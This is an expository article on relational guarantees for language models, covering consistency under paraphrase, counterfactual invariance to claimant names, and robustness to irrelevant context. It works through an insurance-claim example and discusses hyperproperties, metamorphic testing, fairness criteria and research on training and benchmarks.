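# Relational guarantees for language models, agents and recurrent networks

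## What relational guarantees are and how language models produce text

A relational guarantee is an assurance about how a model's outputs on related inputs compare. For example, it can assure that two wordings of a question get the same answer, or that changing a name doesn't change a decision. Most guarantees concern one output at a time, such as that an answer is correct or contains no personal data. The subject draws on formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves facts about programs mathematically, and on software testing, where engineers compared related runs of a program long before language models existed.

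One example runs through what follows. A model reads an insurance claim together with the policy documents and answers "covered" or "not covered". The claim reads: "Thieves broke into Anna Novak's locked cellar on 3 March and took her bicycle." The documents are the general terms and an amendment on theft. Four changes to this input should leave the answer alone:

- The claim is reworded: "On 3 March burglars forced the lock of Anna Novak's cellar and stole her bicycle."
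- The claimant has another name, say Jamal Harris.
- The claim contains an extra sentence about the weather: "It rained that evening."
- The amendment comes before the general terms instead of after them.

Researchers have given models tasks very similar to this one. *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning* (2025) asked seven models whether a simplified hospital insurance policy covered nine claims. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) asked 15 models whether the policyholder was covered in 138 scenarios based on real insurance contracts, using nine forms of the question. Slight changes of form could lead to very different conclusions. Some forms negate the question ("is John not covered?"), so a consistent model has to reverse its yes or no. The required relation between two outputs therefore need not be equality.

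Violations were common in models of the last few years. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, the newest being GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3, on sets of paraphrased factual and mathematical questions. In the worst case, 47% of the sets produced conflicting results. Newer models appear more consistent, but the evidence is limited. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments* (2026), five model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each gave both versions the same verdict in at least nine of ten pairs of reworded moral scenarios. Ten pairs are too few to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 20% one. When the same experiment varied demographic details in ten other scenarios, GPT-5.5 changed its verdict in two of them, or in one when it reasoned at length before answering.

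### Traces, hyperproperties and k-safety

The standard vocabulary comes from *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009). A trace is the record of one run, which for the claims model is the input and the answer. A system is the set T of all traces it can produce. A property of single traces is a set P of acceptable traces, and a system satisfies it when T ⊆ P, meaning that each trace is acceptable on its own. For example, "The answer is always either 'covered' or 'not covered'" is a property of single traces. A hyperproperty is a set H of acceptable systems, which makes it a set of sets of traces. A system satisfies it when its whole set of traces is a member of H, written T ∈ H.

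Relational properties, which constrain how the outputs of two or more runs compare, belong to this wider class. Clarkson and Schneider's main examples come from computer security. One is noninterference, which requires that commands from users with high clearance have no effect on what users with low clearance observe. The requirement on the claims model has the same form, with the sentence about rain in place of those commands.

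*Specifying and Fuzzing Machine-Learning Models* (Enişer, 2025) uses a bank's loan model to distinguish single-run rules from relational ones. An auditor can check the rule "A person with no income should be denied a loan" on each run separately, but needs two runs to check the rule that a rejected applicant must stay rejected after a drop in income.

No single run of the claims model can reveal an inconsistency. Suppose an inspector submits the original claim and gets "covered". A model that answers "covered" to every input is consistent and would have produced the same run. The same holds for "not covered".

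No set P of acceptable single runs can express consistency. A model that always answers "covered" is consistent, and so is one that always answers "not covered", so P would have to contain every input paired with each answer. Any model that gives only these two answers would then satisfy P, including one that answers "covered" for Anna Novak's claim and "not covered" for the rewording.

Benchmark accuracy has this limitation because it averages verdicts on single runs. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Faghih and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's result on each original question with its most frequent result across that question's paraphrases. About 16% of the questions changed label, but accuracy moved by only half a percentage point because changes in opposite directions almost cancelled out.

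The k in k-safety is the maximum number of runs an inspector needs to show a violation. Any violation of an ordinary safety property shows up after finitely many steps and cannot be repaired later. A hyperproperty is k-safety if every violation has a witness of at most k finite traces, meaning that any system able to produce all of those traces also violates the hyperproperty. For a model that always gives the same output for the same input, "these two claims get the same answer" is 2-safety, because two runs with conflicting answers prove a violation whatever the model does on other inputs.

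Two runs are enough to prove that a set of wordings doesn't all get the same answer, even if the set has fifty wordings, because some two of them must disagree. Tolerating some disagreement raises the number of runs needed. The guarantee "at least nine of these ten wordings get the same answer" fails only when at least two wordings get "covered" and at least two get "not covered", so the smallest proof of failure has four runs.

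Clarkson and Schneider prove that every k-safety hyperproperty of a system corresponds to an ordinary safety property of k copies of the system running side by side. A verifier can therefore treat two copies of the claims model as one program, give one copy the original claim and the other the changed claim, and check whether their answers can ever differ. Methods built for single runs then apply to pairs of runs, but they have to analyze a larger program.

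Some relational requirements are not k-safety properties. Systems that make random or otherwise unpredictable choices often need a requirement of the form "for every run there exists another run such that ...", as Beutner and Finkbeiner (2025) explain in *Predicate abstraction for hyperliveness verification*. A few observed runs cannot refute such a requirement, because a matching run might exist that has not been observed. Correnson, Nießen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Symbolic execution for refuting ∀∃ hyperproperties* that refutation takes a run and a proof that no matching run exists. Language models usually make random choices, so it is natural to compare the probabilities of their answers, which requires logics that can express probabilities.

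### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the network computes a score z for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The result is the next-token distribution. The software around the network picks a token from it, appends the token to the text, and calls the network again on the longer text, until the pick is a marker that ends the response. This procedure is autoregressive generation, and it makes the probability of a whole response y₁ … yₙ to an input x a product:

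p(y₁ … yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

If the claims model gives "not" a probability of 0.30 as its first token, then gives "covered" 0.95 and the end marker 0.98, the response "not covered" has probability 0.28, the product of the three. Small shifts in token probabilities accumulate over long responses. A response of 100 tokens has probability 0.37 if each token has probability 0.99, but only 0.13 if each has probability 0.98.

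Temperature controls how random the choice of token is. The software divides every score by a number τ before it applies softmax. If there are two candidate tokens and their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one has probability 0.73 at τ = 1, 0.88 at τ = 0.5 and 0.62 at τ = 2. By convention, "temperature 0" means that the software always takes the most probable token. In theory, the model is then an ordinary function from inputs to responses, and "same answer" is a plain 2-safety property.

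In practice, a model can give different answers to the same question even at temperature 0. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) repeated identical questions to three leading models of the time at this setting. The questions came from a collection of 500 they had distilled from real cases. The models sometimes named different winners for the same question. Anyone comparing a model's responses to a claim and its rewording therefore needs to submit the same claim twice as a baseline.

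A comparison can also use either the generated text or the model's token probabilities. Purushothama and colleagues took the yes-or-no answer from the first token's probabilities rather than the generated text. Two wordings might give "covered" probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99. At temperature 0 the answers would be the same even though the distributions differ widely.

Inside the network, two designs matter here, and Bollig (2026) defines both in *Verification of Neural Networks*. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers of fixed length. At each step it computes the new state from the old state and the current token:

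hₜ = f(A · [hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + b)

Here xₜ encodes the token, A and b are learned weights, and f is a simple nonlinear function. Everything the network retains about the claim has to pass through h. The sentence about rain will normally change h, and the answer stays the same only if that change has no effect by the time the network produces its output.

A transformer, the design behind current large language models, keeps a separate vector for every token and combines them by attention. For each position, the network computes a query vector q, and for every token i that the position can attend to, a key k⁽ⁱ⁾ and a value v⁽ⁱ⁾. It takes the scalar product of q with each key, converts the results into weights pᵢ with softmax, and outputs the weighted sum Σ pᵢ v⁽ⁱ⁾. The weights are all positive and sum to 1, so adding a sentence always takes some weight away from the rest of the text. The network typically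 represents word order by adding a positional encoding, a vector that depends on the token's position, to each token's own vector. Moving the theft amendment to the front therefore changes the numbers the network computes with, even though the wording of every sentence stays the same.

An agent puts the model in a loop with tools and an environment. The model writes an action, such as a query to the insurer's policy database. A tool carries it out, and the software appends the result, called the observation, to the text and calls the model again. The trace now contains all actions and observations in order. A single changed word can lead to a different query, which returns different documents. Enişer describes the same effect in much simpler agents that steer a simulated lunar lander, where the game calls the agent at every step, so even a small change to the starting position may alter everything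 after it.

### Tests and certificates

An insurer who wants evidence of consistency can get it in three strengths. Testing is the weakest and takes the least work. The insurer chooses some pairs of inputs, runs the model on them, and looks for violations. The established form of testing for relational requirements is metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed in 1998.

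Testing needs an oracle, a procedure that decides whether a response, or a set of responses, satisfies the requirement. For a single response the oracle usually has to know the right answer. For many systems that answer is unknown, ambiguous or too expensive to obtain, as the survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) observes. A metamorphic relation avoids the difficulty. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as an implication:

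Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

If the inputs are related by Rᵢ, the outputs must be related by Rₒ. For rewording, Rᵢ is "x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁" and Rₒ is "f(x₁) = f(x₂)". In one test, GPT-4 had to judge whether a description of a man playing implied that he was performing. It answered "neutral" for the original input and "entailment" for a paraphrase. The tester could tell that at least one answer was wrong without knowing which.

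Their catalogue of 191 relations from earlier research includes paraphrasing, swapping names, adding irrelevant sentences and shuffling sentences, which closely match all four changes to the insurance claim. They implemented 36 relations and ran about 560,000 tests on three models. On average, 18% of the tests found a violation. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, reports that about 62% of the 937 violations the team checked by hand were real faults. The rest were false alarms, for example because the transformation had changed the meaning or because the two outputs differed but were both acceptable.

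Enişer treats metamorphic relations as k-safety properties, so testers and provers can work from the same specification. One genuine violation refutes the property, but a test run that finds none, unlike a proof, shows only that the property held for the pairs tested. Even a proof that a model is consistent doesn't show that it is correct, since a model that rejects every claim passes all four comparisons.

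A statistical certificate goes further than a test: the certifier draws variants at random from a stated distribution and derives a bound that holds with a stated confidence. For example, if 300 independently drawn rewordings all get the same answer as the original, the share of rewordings in that distribution that get a different answer is below 1%, with 95% confidence. The bound applies only to rewordings like those the paraphrase generator writes. It doesn't cover those of a claimant who tries phrasings until one works.

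A deterministic certificate is a proven bound that holds with certainty, given the model and the specification. If the variant set is small and the model always gives the same output for the same input, we can get one by running the model on the claim with each of, say, 10,000 listed names and comparing the outputs. For larger sets, a proof has to cover many inputs at once without running the model on each.

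A certifying method is sound if it never certifies a property that fails, and complete if it certifies every property that holds. Either is trivial to achieve alone, because a method that certifies nothing is sound and one that certifies everything is complete. Many practical provers are sound but incomplete. They compute a range that is guaranteed to contain the model's true outputs but may be too wide, so a property they fail to certify may still hold. A statistical certifier is sound only up to its confidence level. At 95% confidence, it may issue a false bound in up to one case in twenty.

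### Three obstacles to a proof

Much of the work on verifying neural networks concerns networks with a fixed number of input values, but text has no fixed length, and a claim can always grow by another irrelevant sentence. Bollig proves that, for recurrent networks that read strings of any length, no algorithm can decide in general even whether a network classifies at least one string as positive. Capping the length makes the problem finite but little easier, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens.

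The response is also a sequence, and the guarantee compares two responses. Each token depends on all the tokens before it, so once the responses diverge, the network computes every later token from different texts. The responses can also agree in substance but differ in length and wording, as "Covered" and "Yes, the policy pays for the bicycle" do. Beutner and Finkbeiner handle a similar difficulty in ordinary programs with observation points, which are the places in each run where the comparison applies. A specification for the claims model could compare only the final verdicts, but that would require a reliable rule for extracting a verdict from free text.

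The hardest gap is the lack of a formal definition of "means the same". Bollig remarks that anyone who could write down exactly when a picture shows a dog would probably not need a neural network to classify images, and sameness of meaning is no easier to define. Researchers therefore approximate it. Faghih and colleagues generated paraphrases with one model, had the same model check them, and filtered those that passed with a second model that tests whether each sentence implies the other. Human annotators agreed that the two questions had exactly the same meaning in 92 to 98% of pairs, depending on the dataset.

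The remaining few percent can matter a lot in insurance. "Thieves took Anna Novak's bicycle from her cellar" leaves out the original claim's detail that the cellar was locked, though it otherwise seems a fair paraphrase. If the policy covers theft only from locked rooms, the two versions may need different answers, and a proof that the model answers them alike would then certify a mistake.

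## Stating that an answer should not change when a protected detail changes

A guarantee that a claim about Anna Novak's bicycle and one about Jamal Harris's bicycle get the same answer has to be based on cause and effect, because the two claims don't mean the same thing. The claimant's name affects the text of the claim, but it should not affect the answer. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) formally defined this requirement, which they call counterfactual invariance, in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*.

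### Potential outcomes and the definition

Potential outcomes are a notation for what would happen under different circumstances. In a drug trial, each patient has two potential outcomes, their health with the drug and their health without it. Doctors can observe only one of the two for each patient.

For the insurance claim, let Z be the claimant's name and X the text that the insurer receives. X(Anna Novak) is the text this theft would produce if the claimant had that name. X(Jamal Harris) is the text the same theft would produce under the other name, with everything that the name doesn't cause left as it was. The insurer receives one of these texts, and the other is a counterfactual. Counterfactual invariance to Z means that the predictor f gives the same output whichever name the claimant has:

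f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′ of Z

The equality must hold with probability one. This requirement compares two runs, so it is a relational property. It treats the model as an ordinary function, with one output for each input. If the model samples its answers, whoever writes the specification has to decide whether the two runs use the same random draws.

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) had already proposed a closely related definition for decisions about people. A prediction is counterfactually fair if, given everything known about a person, its probability distribution would be the same if that person's protected attribute, such as race, were different. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) proves that the two definitions are equivalent.

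Kusner and colleagues also explain how to compute a counterfactual. They start from structural equations, which express each variable as a function of its causes and of unobserved background factors. For the claim, the equation is X = g(Z, U), where U stands for the theft itself and everything else that the name doesn't cause. The computation has three steps:

1. Infer the background U from the observed text: the burglary, the date, the locked cellar, the bicycle.
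2. Set the name Z to its new value.
3. Recompute the text with the same U: "Thieves broke into Jamal Harris's locked cellar on 3 March and took his bicycle."

The pronoun changes because it depends on the claimant, and the lock stays because it doesn't.

Kusner and colleagues use a car insurance example to show that deleting the attribute from the input is not enough to make a prediction fair. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. In a simple version, the preference for red is X = A + U, where A is 1 for members of this group and 0 for others, and U is aggressiveness, which alone determines accidents. If the price is based on X alone, members of the group pay more for the same driving. A regression on both X and A can recover X − A = U, which doesn't change with A, so the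 fair price uses the protected attribute. Similarly, deleting "Anna Novak" from the claim leaves "her" in the text, and a longer claim may contain many more hints.

### Testing for invariance in ordinary data

Most datasets contain only one version of each text. Veitch and colleagues therefore looked for statistical patterns that every invariant predictor must show in ordinary data that include Z. The pattern depends on the process that produced the data.

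In some data, the text causes the label, as when an adjuster reads a claim and then decides whether the policy covers it. In other data, the label causes the text, as when a company builds a training set by asking writers to invent some claims that the policy covers and some that it doesn't.

In both cases the attribute Z can be associated with the label Y although neither causes the other. They may have a common cause, for instance if adjusters are stricter in a region where certain names are frequent. Selection can have the same effect, for instance if the archive keeps only claims that led to a complaint, and both the name and the decision affect who complains. An invariant predictor must then satisfy one of these conditions:

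| How the data came about | Condition on the predictions | Name in fairness research |
|---|---|---|
| Text causes label; name and label have a common cause | f(X) is independent of Z | Demographic parity |
| Text causes label; selection links name and label, and the link is purely spurious | f(X) is independent of Z among texts with the same label | Equalized odds |
| Label causes text | f(X) is independent of Z among texts with the same label | Equalized odds |

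The conditions hold because an invariant predictor can use only the part of the text that Z doesn't influence. When the text causes the label and a common cause links name and label, this part is unrelated to Z, so the predictions must have the same distribution for every name. When the label causes the text, this part carries information about the label, which is associated with Z. The distribution of predictions may then differ between names overall, but not among texts with the same label.

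Suppose the writers invent 1,000 covered and 1,000 uncovered claims, and give Czech names to 80% of the covered claims and 20% of the uncovered ones. A predictor that uses only the facts and is always right answers "covered" for 80% of the claims with Czech names and 20% of the rest. It is invariant to the name and satisfies equalized odds, but it violates demographic parity.

Veitch and colleagues turn the conditions into training penalties. They use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of distance between two probability distributions that is zero when the two are identical. For an attribute with two values, the penalty for demographic parity is

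MMD( P(f(X) | Z = 0), P(f(X) | Z = 1) )

For equalized odds, they compute the same distance separately for each label and add the results. Training then minimizes the prediction error plus the penalty weighted by λ. The method needs no pairs of texts.

They tested it on BERT, a small language model from 2018, with Amazon reviews. In one experiment they flipped a coin for each review, marked the words "the" and "a" according to the result, and arranged for the coin to be associated with the rating. Reviewers write a text to explain their rating, so the label causes the text. The penalty that matches this causal direction reduced the share of reviews whose predicted label changed with the marks to 1.4%. The best result with the mismatched penalty was 2.8%, with lower accuracy. On natural reviews, the researchers swapped positive and negative adjectives, and the mismatched penalty made the model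 more sensitive to the swap.

### Why passing the test proves little

Fawkes and Evans generalize the independence conditions and show that a predictor can satisfy them without being close to invariant. Their proof uses a simple model with two coin flips, which we can translate into insurance terms.

Suppose 400 people claim for a stolen bicycle or a stolen laptop, and their names come from group A or group B, with 100 claims in each combination. The predictor answers as follows:

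| | Bicycle | Laptop | Share answered "covered" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | covered | not covered | 50% |
| Group B | not covered | covered | 50% |

The predictor satisfies demographic parity. It also satisfies equalized odds if half the rooms in each combination were locked and the right answer depends only on whether the room was locked. But changing the name from one group to the other reverses the answer to every claim.

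More generally, each claim belongs to one of four types: the predictor accepts it under both names, under neither, only under a name from A, or only under a name from B. The test measures only the acceptance rates of the two groups, and many mixtures of types produce the same rates. If names are assigned at random and both groups have the acceptance rate q, the formula in Fawkes and Evans's example implies that the share of claims whose answer depends on the name can lie anywhere between 0 and 2 · min(q, 1 − q). At q = 50% the share can be anything from 0 to 100%, and at q = 90% it is at most 20%. Independence alone therefore sets no limit on this share, although a very high or very low acceptance rate keeps it small.

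Fawkes and Evans also prove that, among models with finitely many possible values that pass the independence tests, the invariant ones have measure zero, so a model picked at random from those that pass is almost certainly not exactly invariant. This result is limited because trained models aren't picked at random and a model can be very close to invariant without being exactly so. The penalties did reduce label changes in Veitch and colleagues' experiments.

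They also show that in almost all such causal models, a predictor is invariant only if it uses nothing that the attribute influences. If the attribute influences every input, only a constant predictor is invariant, such as one that always answers "covered".

If an insurer can run the model, writing the second version of each claim and comparing the answers is a better test than these statistics. In the example with bicycles and laptops, one swapped claim is enough to show the dependence. The quality of this evidence depends on how well the second version is written.

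### What else has to change with the attribute

A name suggests several attributes at once. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) asked six models to fill a blank in a sentence with one of two first names and collected 300,000 responses. Gender had the largest effect on the choice, followed by age, the popularity of the name and race. Replacing Anna Novak with Jamal Harris changes at least the apparent gender and ethnicity, so if the answer changes, we can't tell which attribute caused it.

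If the insurer guarantees the same answer for every name on a list, it needs no such diagnosis, because any change violates the guarantee. A guarantee about ethnicity does need the diagnosis, and it also depends on which cue is used to indicate ethnicity. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that Tonneau and colleagues found, across 14.8 million prompts, that different cues for the same group changed responses in only partly overlapping ways.

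*EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage, uses three kinds of swap to separate the effects of gender and name. The main one changes the patient's gender and first name together and keeps the complaint, vital signs and medical history. Another changes only the gender, which produces patients such as "Keisha, 59-year-old male". The third changes only the name, replacing Keisha with Aaliyah, for example, which comes from the same gender and race pool. *Compared to What?* (2026) reports that swapping a patient's gender often changes answers no more than a harmless paraphrase does, so any such comparison also needs a baseline.

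Some attributes are spread through the whole text. An insurer may want the same answer whether or not the claimant is a native speaker, and no single word encodes that. A language model can rewrite the claim to change such an attribute, but in *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that these rewrites also change other things. GPT-4o corrected typos almost every time, whatever it was asked to change. They studied reward models, which score responses during the training of language models, and proposed rewriting each text twice, first to change the attribute and then to change it back. Comparing the two rewrites cancels the effect of the typo correction, because both texts have been through it. This method works for average effects if the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score is additive. It can't show that any individual pair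 differs in only one attribute.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object to the idea of changing sex and nothing else. They discuss a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley, which admitted 44% of male and 35% of female applicants. The gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments, and it disappeared within departments. The usual causal diagram treats sex as a trait that causes the choice of department, so an analyst can vary sex and hold department fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many of these supposed effects of sex are part of what it means socially to be a woman. If so, changing a person's sex while holding all of them fixed does not give a coherent comparison.

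For text, *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) avoids the question of what it would mean to change the person by changing only words that name a group. This makes the comparison well defined but narrower. A guarantee about single words doesn't cover changing "Christians go to church" to "Jews go to temple", which takes two coordinated changes. Similarly, a proof that names don't affect the claims model's answer would not show that the model treats ethnic groups equally, because a claimant's address could still affect the answer.

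### When the attribute should matter

A patient's sex can determine whether a claim for hospital treatment makes sense. For this reason, *EQUITRIAGE* excludes 22 cases, including pregnancies and prostate complaints, from its gender swaps. Garg and colleagues use the term "asymmetric counterfactuals" for pairs that should get different outputs. In their example, for a classifier that detects toxic comments, "That's so gay" is more likely to be an insult than "That's so straight".

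*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) presents 16,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which call for treating groups differently. Under US law, for example, a synagogue hiring an executive director may restrict its search to Jewish candidates. Of 37 earlier fairness benchmarks it reviews, 32 treat differences between groups as a fault. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored nearly perfectly on two benchmarks of that type but rarely above 75% on the new questions. Instructions to avoid bias usually made models worse at recognizing legitimate differences. One model correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but after the instruction it answered that neither sex was.

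A specification therefore has to divide the inputs. It requires equal answers where the attribute is irrelevant, and elsewhere it either states the right answer for each value of the attribute or makes no demand. Letting a language model decide where the attribute is relevant is risky. In *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B judged the patient's gender relevant in none of the neurology cases when it had a female persona, in 33% with a male persona and in 50% with no specified gender. GPT-4.1 judged it relevant in 17% of cases under all three conditions, which is consistent but not necessarily right.

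The division between symmetric and asymmetric pairs can also fail in training. Garg and colleagues penalized a classifier for giving different outputs on pairs of comments that differ in a group word. They tried applying the penalty only to harmless comments, to exclude the asymmetric pairs, but the classifier still learned to ignore the group words, and its outputs on toxic pairs also converged.

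### Training a language model towards invariance

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, carried the idea over to open-ended responses. They built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in race (black or white) or gender (female or male), and a language model labelled each pair under a policy developed with domain experts:

- 1,737 pairs are invariant: the responses should give the same advice in the same tone, as with cooking instructions.
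- 379 pairs are dependent: the attribute changes what a correct answer contains, as in a request for notable female or male filmmakers.
- 466 pairs are agnostic: both approaches are reasonable, as with advice before a blind date.

They first examined GRPO, a standard method in post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant. The model writes 16 responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and training makes the responses with above-average scores more likely. GRPO never compares the two prompts of a pair. It made a four-billion-parameter Qwen model's responses more helpful but also more biased. The model was nearly unbiased before this step because its earlier fine-tuning used only prompts that mention no people.

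The reward model is part of the cause. In 69% of comparisons, it scored identical responses higher when the prompt mentioned a white person rather than a black person, and in 74%, when it mentioned a man rather than a woman. A constant bonus for one group cancels out because GRPO compares only responses to the same prompt. But the reward model also scores responses higher when they are tailored to the group in the prompt, so GRPO trains the model to tailor them. Responses written for the white version gained 0.33 points when scored under that version, while responses written for the black version gained only 0.15 under theirs.

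The remedy is to equalize rewards across each invariant pair. Let x and x′ be the two prompts, y and y′ responses to them, and r the score. Comparing the average of r(x, y) directly with that of r(x′, y′) is unreliable, because scores under different prompts have no common scale. Demir and colleagues therefore use a fixed substitution τ, which turns "she" into "he", "black" into "white" and so on, and compare both sets of responses under the same prompt. Training reduces

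½ (E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½ (E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])²

where E denotes the average over the model's responses. Harmless differences in wording cost nothing as long as the scores agree.

Models trained this way were about as helpful as those trained with plain GRPO. Three language models judged whether the advice, the tone and the assumed ability of the reader would be the same for the other group, and they rated these models highest. On many criteria, the judges agreed with each other only slightly more than expected by chance, although the comparison averages over many responses.

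Bias still increased under the new method, but less than under plain GRPO. On DiscrimEval, a benchmark of yes-or-no decisions such as loan approvals, the gap between groups ended far above its starting value. When the training data also included dependent pairs and prompts without people, the gap ended as large as under plain GRPO, although the judges still preferred the new method's responses.

Demir and colleagues also tried to directly make the next-token probabilities agree. The probabilities became very similar, but small differences accumulated over long responses. When asked about the role of a male change management executive, one such model described the job and added that gender doesn't matter. For a female executive, it described promoting gender equality as a central part of the job.

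None of these methods yields a guarantee. Training balances the penalty against helpfulness, so it can leave both imperfect. Even a penalty of zero would show only that average scores agree, and different advice can earn the same score. Training also covers a limited set of prompts, so any assurance has to come from examining the trained model, for instance through a statistical certificate based on sampled prompt pairs.

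Garg and colleagues trained their toxicity classifier with 35 group words and held back 12 others for testing. On harmless comments, the average difference between paired outputs fell from 0.140 to 0.002 for the words used in training, but only from 0.091 to 0.076 for the held-out words.

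## Stating that irrelevant context should not matter

The rain on the evening of the theft has no bearing on whether the policy covers Anna Novak's bicycle. To turn this into a requirement, let R be a function that extracts everything relevant from an input x, which here consists of the claim and the policy documents. A model f ignores irrelevant context if, for all inputs x and x′,

R(x) = R(x′) ⇒ f(x) = f(x′)

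For the theft, R(x) could be the list "theft, bicycle, locked cellar, 3 March" together with the policy terms. The sentence about rain doesn't change this list, so it must not change the answer. The condition compares two runs. Unlike counterfactual invariance, it doesn't require an account of what caused the text.

R sorts inputs into groups, and the model must give the same answer to every input in a group. Only a constant model meets this condition if R returns the same value for every input, since they all fall into one group, whereas every model meets it if R returns the whole text, since each input is then its own group. A small addition to R can therefore exclude the cases the guarantee was meant to cover. For example, if R also counts the words, its value changes whenever someone adds a sentence, so the condition no longer requires the model to give the same answer when the rain is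 added.

Computer security has used conditions of this form for decades. Noninterference, which forbids secret inputs from affecting public outputs, is the case where R returns only the public inputs. This is often too strict. *A Model for Delimited Information Release* (2004) points out that it rules out even password checking, because a failed login reveals that the guess was wrong. Declassification is the deliberate release of part of a secret, and Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, define it by comparing runs. For example, a program reveals at most the parity of a secret number if any two secrets with the same parity lead to the same public output. R then returns the public inputs and the released part of the secret. *Compositional security definitions for higher-order where declassification* (2026) explains that two runs may legitimately diverge once the program has released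 something that differs between them.

### Why R is hard to write

If R gives the same value for two inputs with different correct answers, every model that satisfies the condition gets at least one of them wrong. This happens, for example, if the policy covers theft only from locked rooms and R leaves out whether the room was locked. R therefore has to keep every detail that could change the correct answer. The R that does this with the least information is the function that returns the correct answer, and anyone who could compute that function would not need the model.

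A broader R keeps every fact that some clause of the policy mentions, without working out the verdict. Extracting these facts from open text is still a large part of an adjuster's job. "Burglars forced the lock" implies that the cellar was locked. "Half the building had a key" might mean that it doesn't count as locked, depending on how the policy uses the word. A language model could extract the facts, and the insurer could then pass only those facts to the model that decides the claim. But the extractor's output might also change when the claimant mentions rain, so the same problem arises one step earlier.

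A list of irrelevant sentences can't replace R, because whether a sentence is relevant depends on the rest of the input. Suppose Anna Novak claims for a soaked carpet under a policy that covers storm damage but not leaks from pipes. The sentence "It rained that evening" may determine whether her claim is paid. R can allow for this by including the weather only if the claim concerns a storm. Sabelfeld and Sands describe the same technique in security, where a program may release its most sensitive information only if a payment exceeds a threshold.

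Two sentences can also be irrelevant singly and decisive together. Suppose the policy excludes thefts from houses that have stood empty for more than 60 days. "The cellar belongs to the house in Mill Street" doesn't affect the original claim. "The house in Mill Street has stood empty since December" doesn't affect it either, as long as nothing connects that house with the theft. With both sentences, the policy no longer covers the bicycle. If a and b are the two sentences,

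R(x + a) = R(x) and R(x + b) = R(x), but R(x + a + b) ≠ R(x)

A guarantee that covers adding one sentence from a list doesn't extend to adding several at once. A list of 20 sentences allows 20 single additions but more than a million combinations, and someone has to establish which of these are harmless.

### Finding pairs without writing R in full

A test needs only pairs of inputs on which R is known to agree. Such pairs are easy to find when the inputs have labelled fields. An insurer can replace the free text with a form that has fields for the item, the place, the lock, the date and any remarks. R returns every field except the remarks, so a simple program can check whether two forms agree on R. But claimants may put relevant facts in the wrong field. If someone writes under "remarks" that the lock had been broken for weeks, a model that satisfies the condition has to ignore that fact.

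Templates let researchers use running text while controlling what goes into it. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) inserted one sentence into school arithmetic problems, such as a statement of somebody's shoe size, and checked by hand that the solution stayed the same. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated problems from graphs of quantities and added distractors to the graphs, so they controlled exactly what was irrelevant. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) used puzzles about the order of people in a line and added statements about people who aren't in it. The added statements in such puzzles are certain to be irrelevant, but the text is far more uniform than real insurance claims.

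For realistic text, someone has to judge relevance case by case. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added whole documents and chat histories to existing benchmark questions, then removed the 2.7% of the data in which the addition helped to solve the problem. Such a filter can miss text that gives a reader good reason to choose a different answer, even though such text is also relevant.

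### Experiments with distractors

The classic experiment is GSM-IC, by Shi and colleagues. They took 100 arithmetic problems, produced 58,052 versions with one irrelevant sentence (a distractor) added to each, and tested models on a sample of 4,000. Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, was given an example showing how to write out intermediate steps. It solved 95% of the original problems, but its accuracy fell to 72.4% with a distractor. For only 6% of the problems did it answer every sampled version correctly, with about 40 versions per problem on average. The 6% is the more informative figure for a relational guarantee, because one distractor is enough to break the guarantee for a problem. Accuracy was 63.1% with distractors on the topic of the problem and 80.7% with unrelated ones. Taking the majority answer of 20 responses raised average accuracy to 88.1%, but every sampled version was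 still answered correctly for only 30% of the problems.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made the distractors harder to dismiss. Each of their GSM-NoOp problems contains a clause that looks relevant but does not affect the answer, such as a remark that some of the kiwis in a counting problem are small. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, and the accuracy of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, fell from 92.7% to 77.4%.

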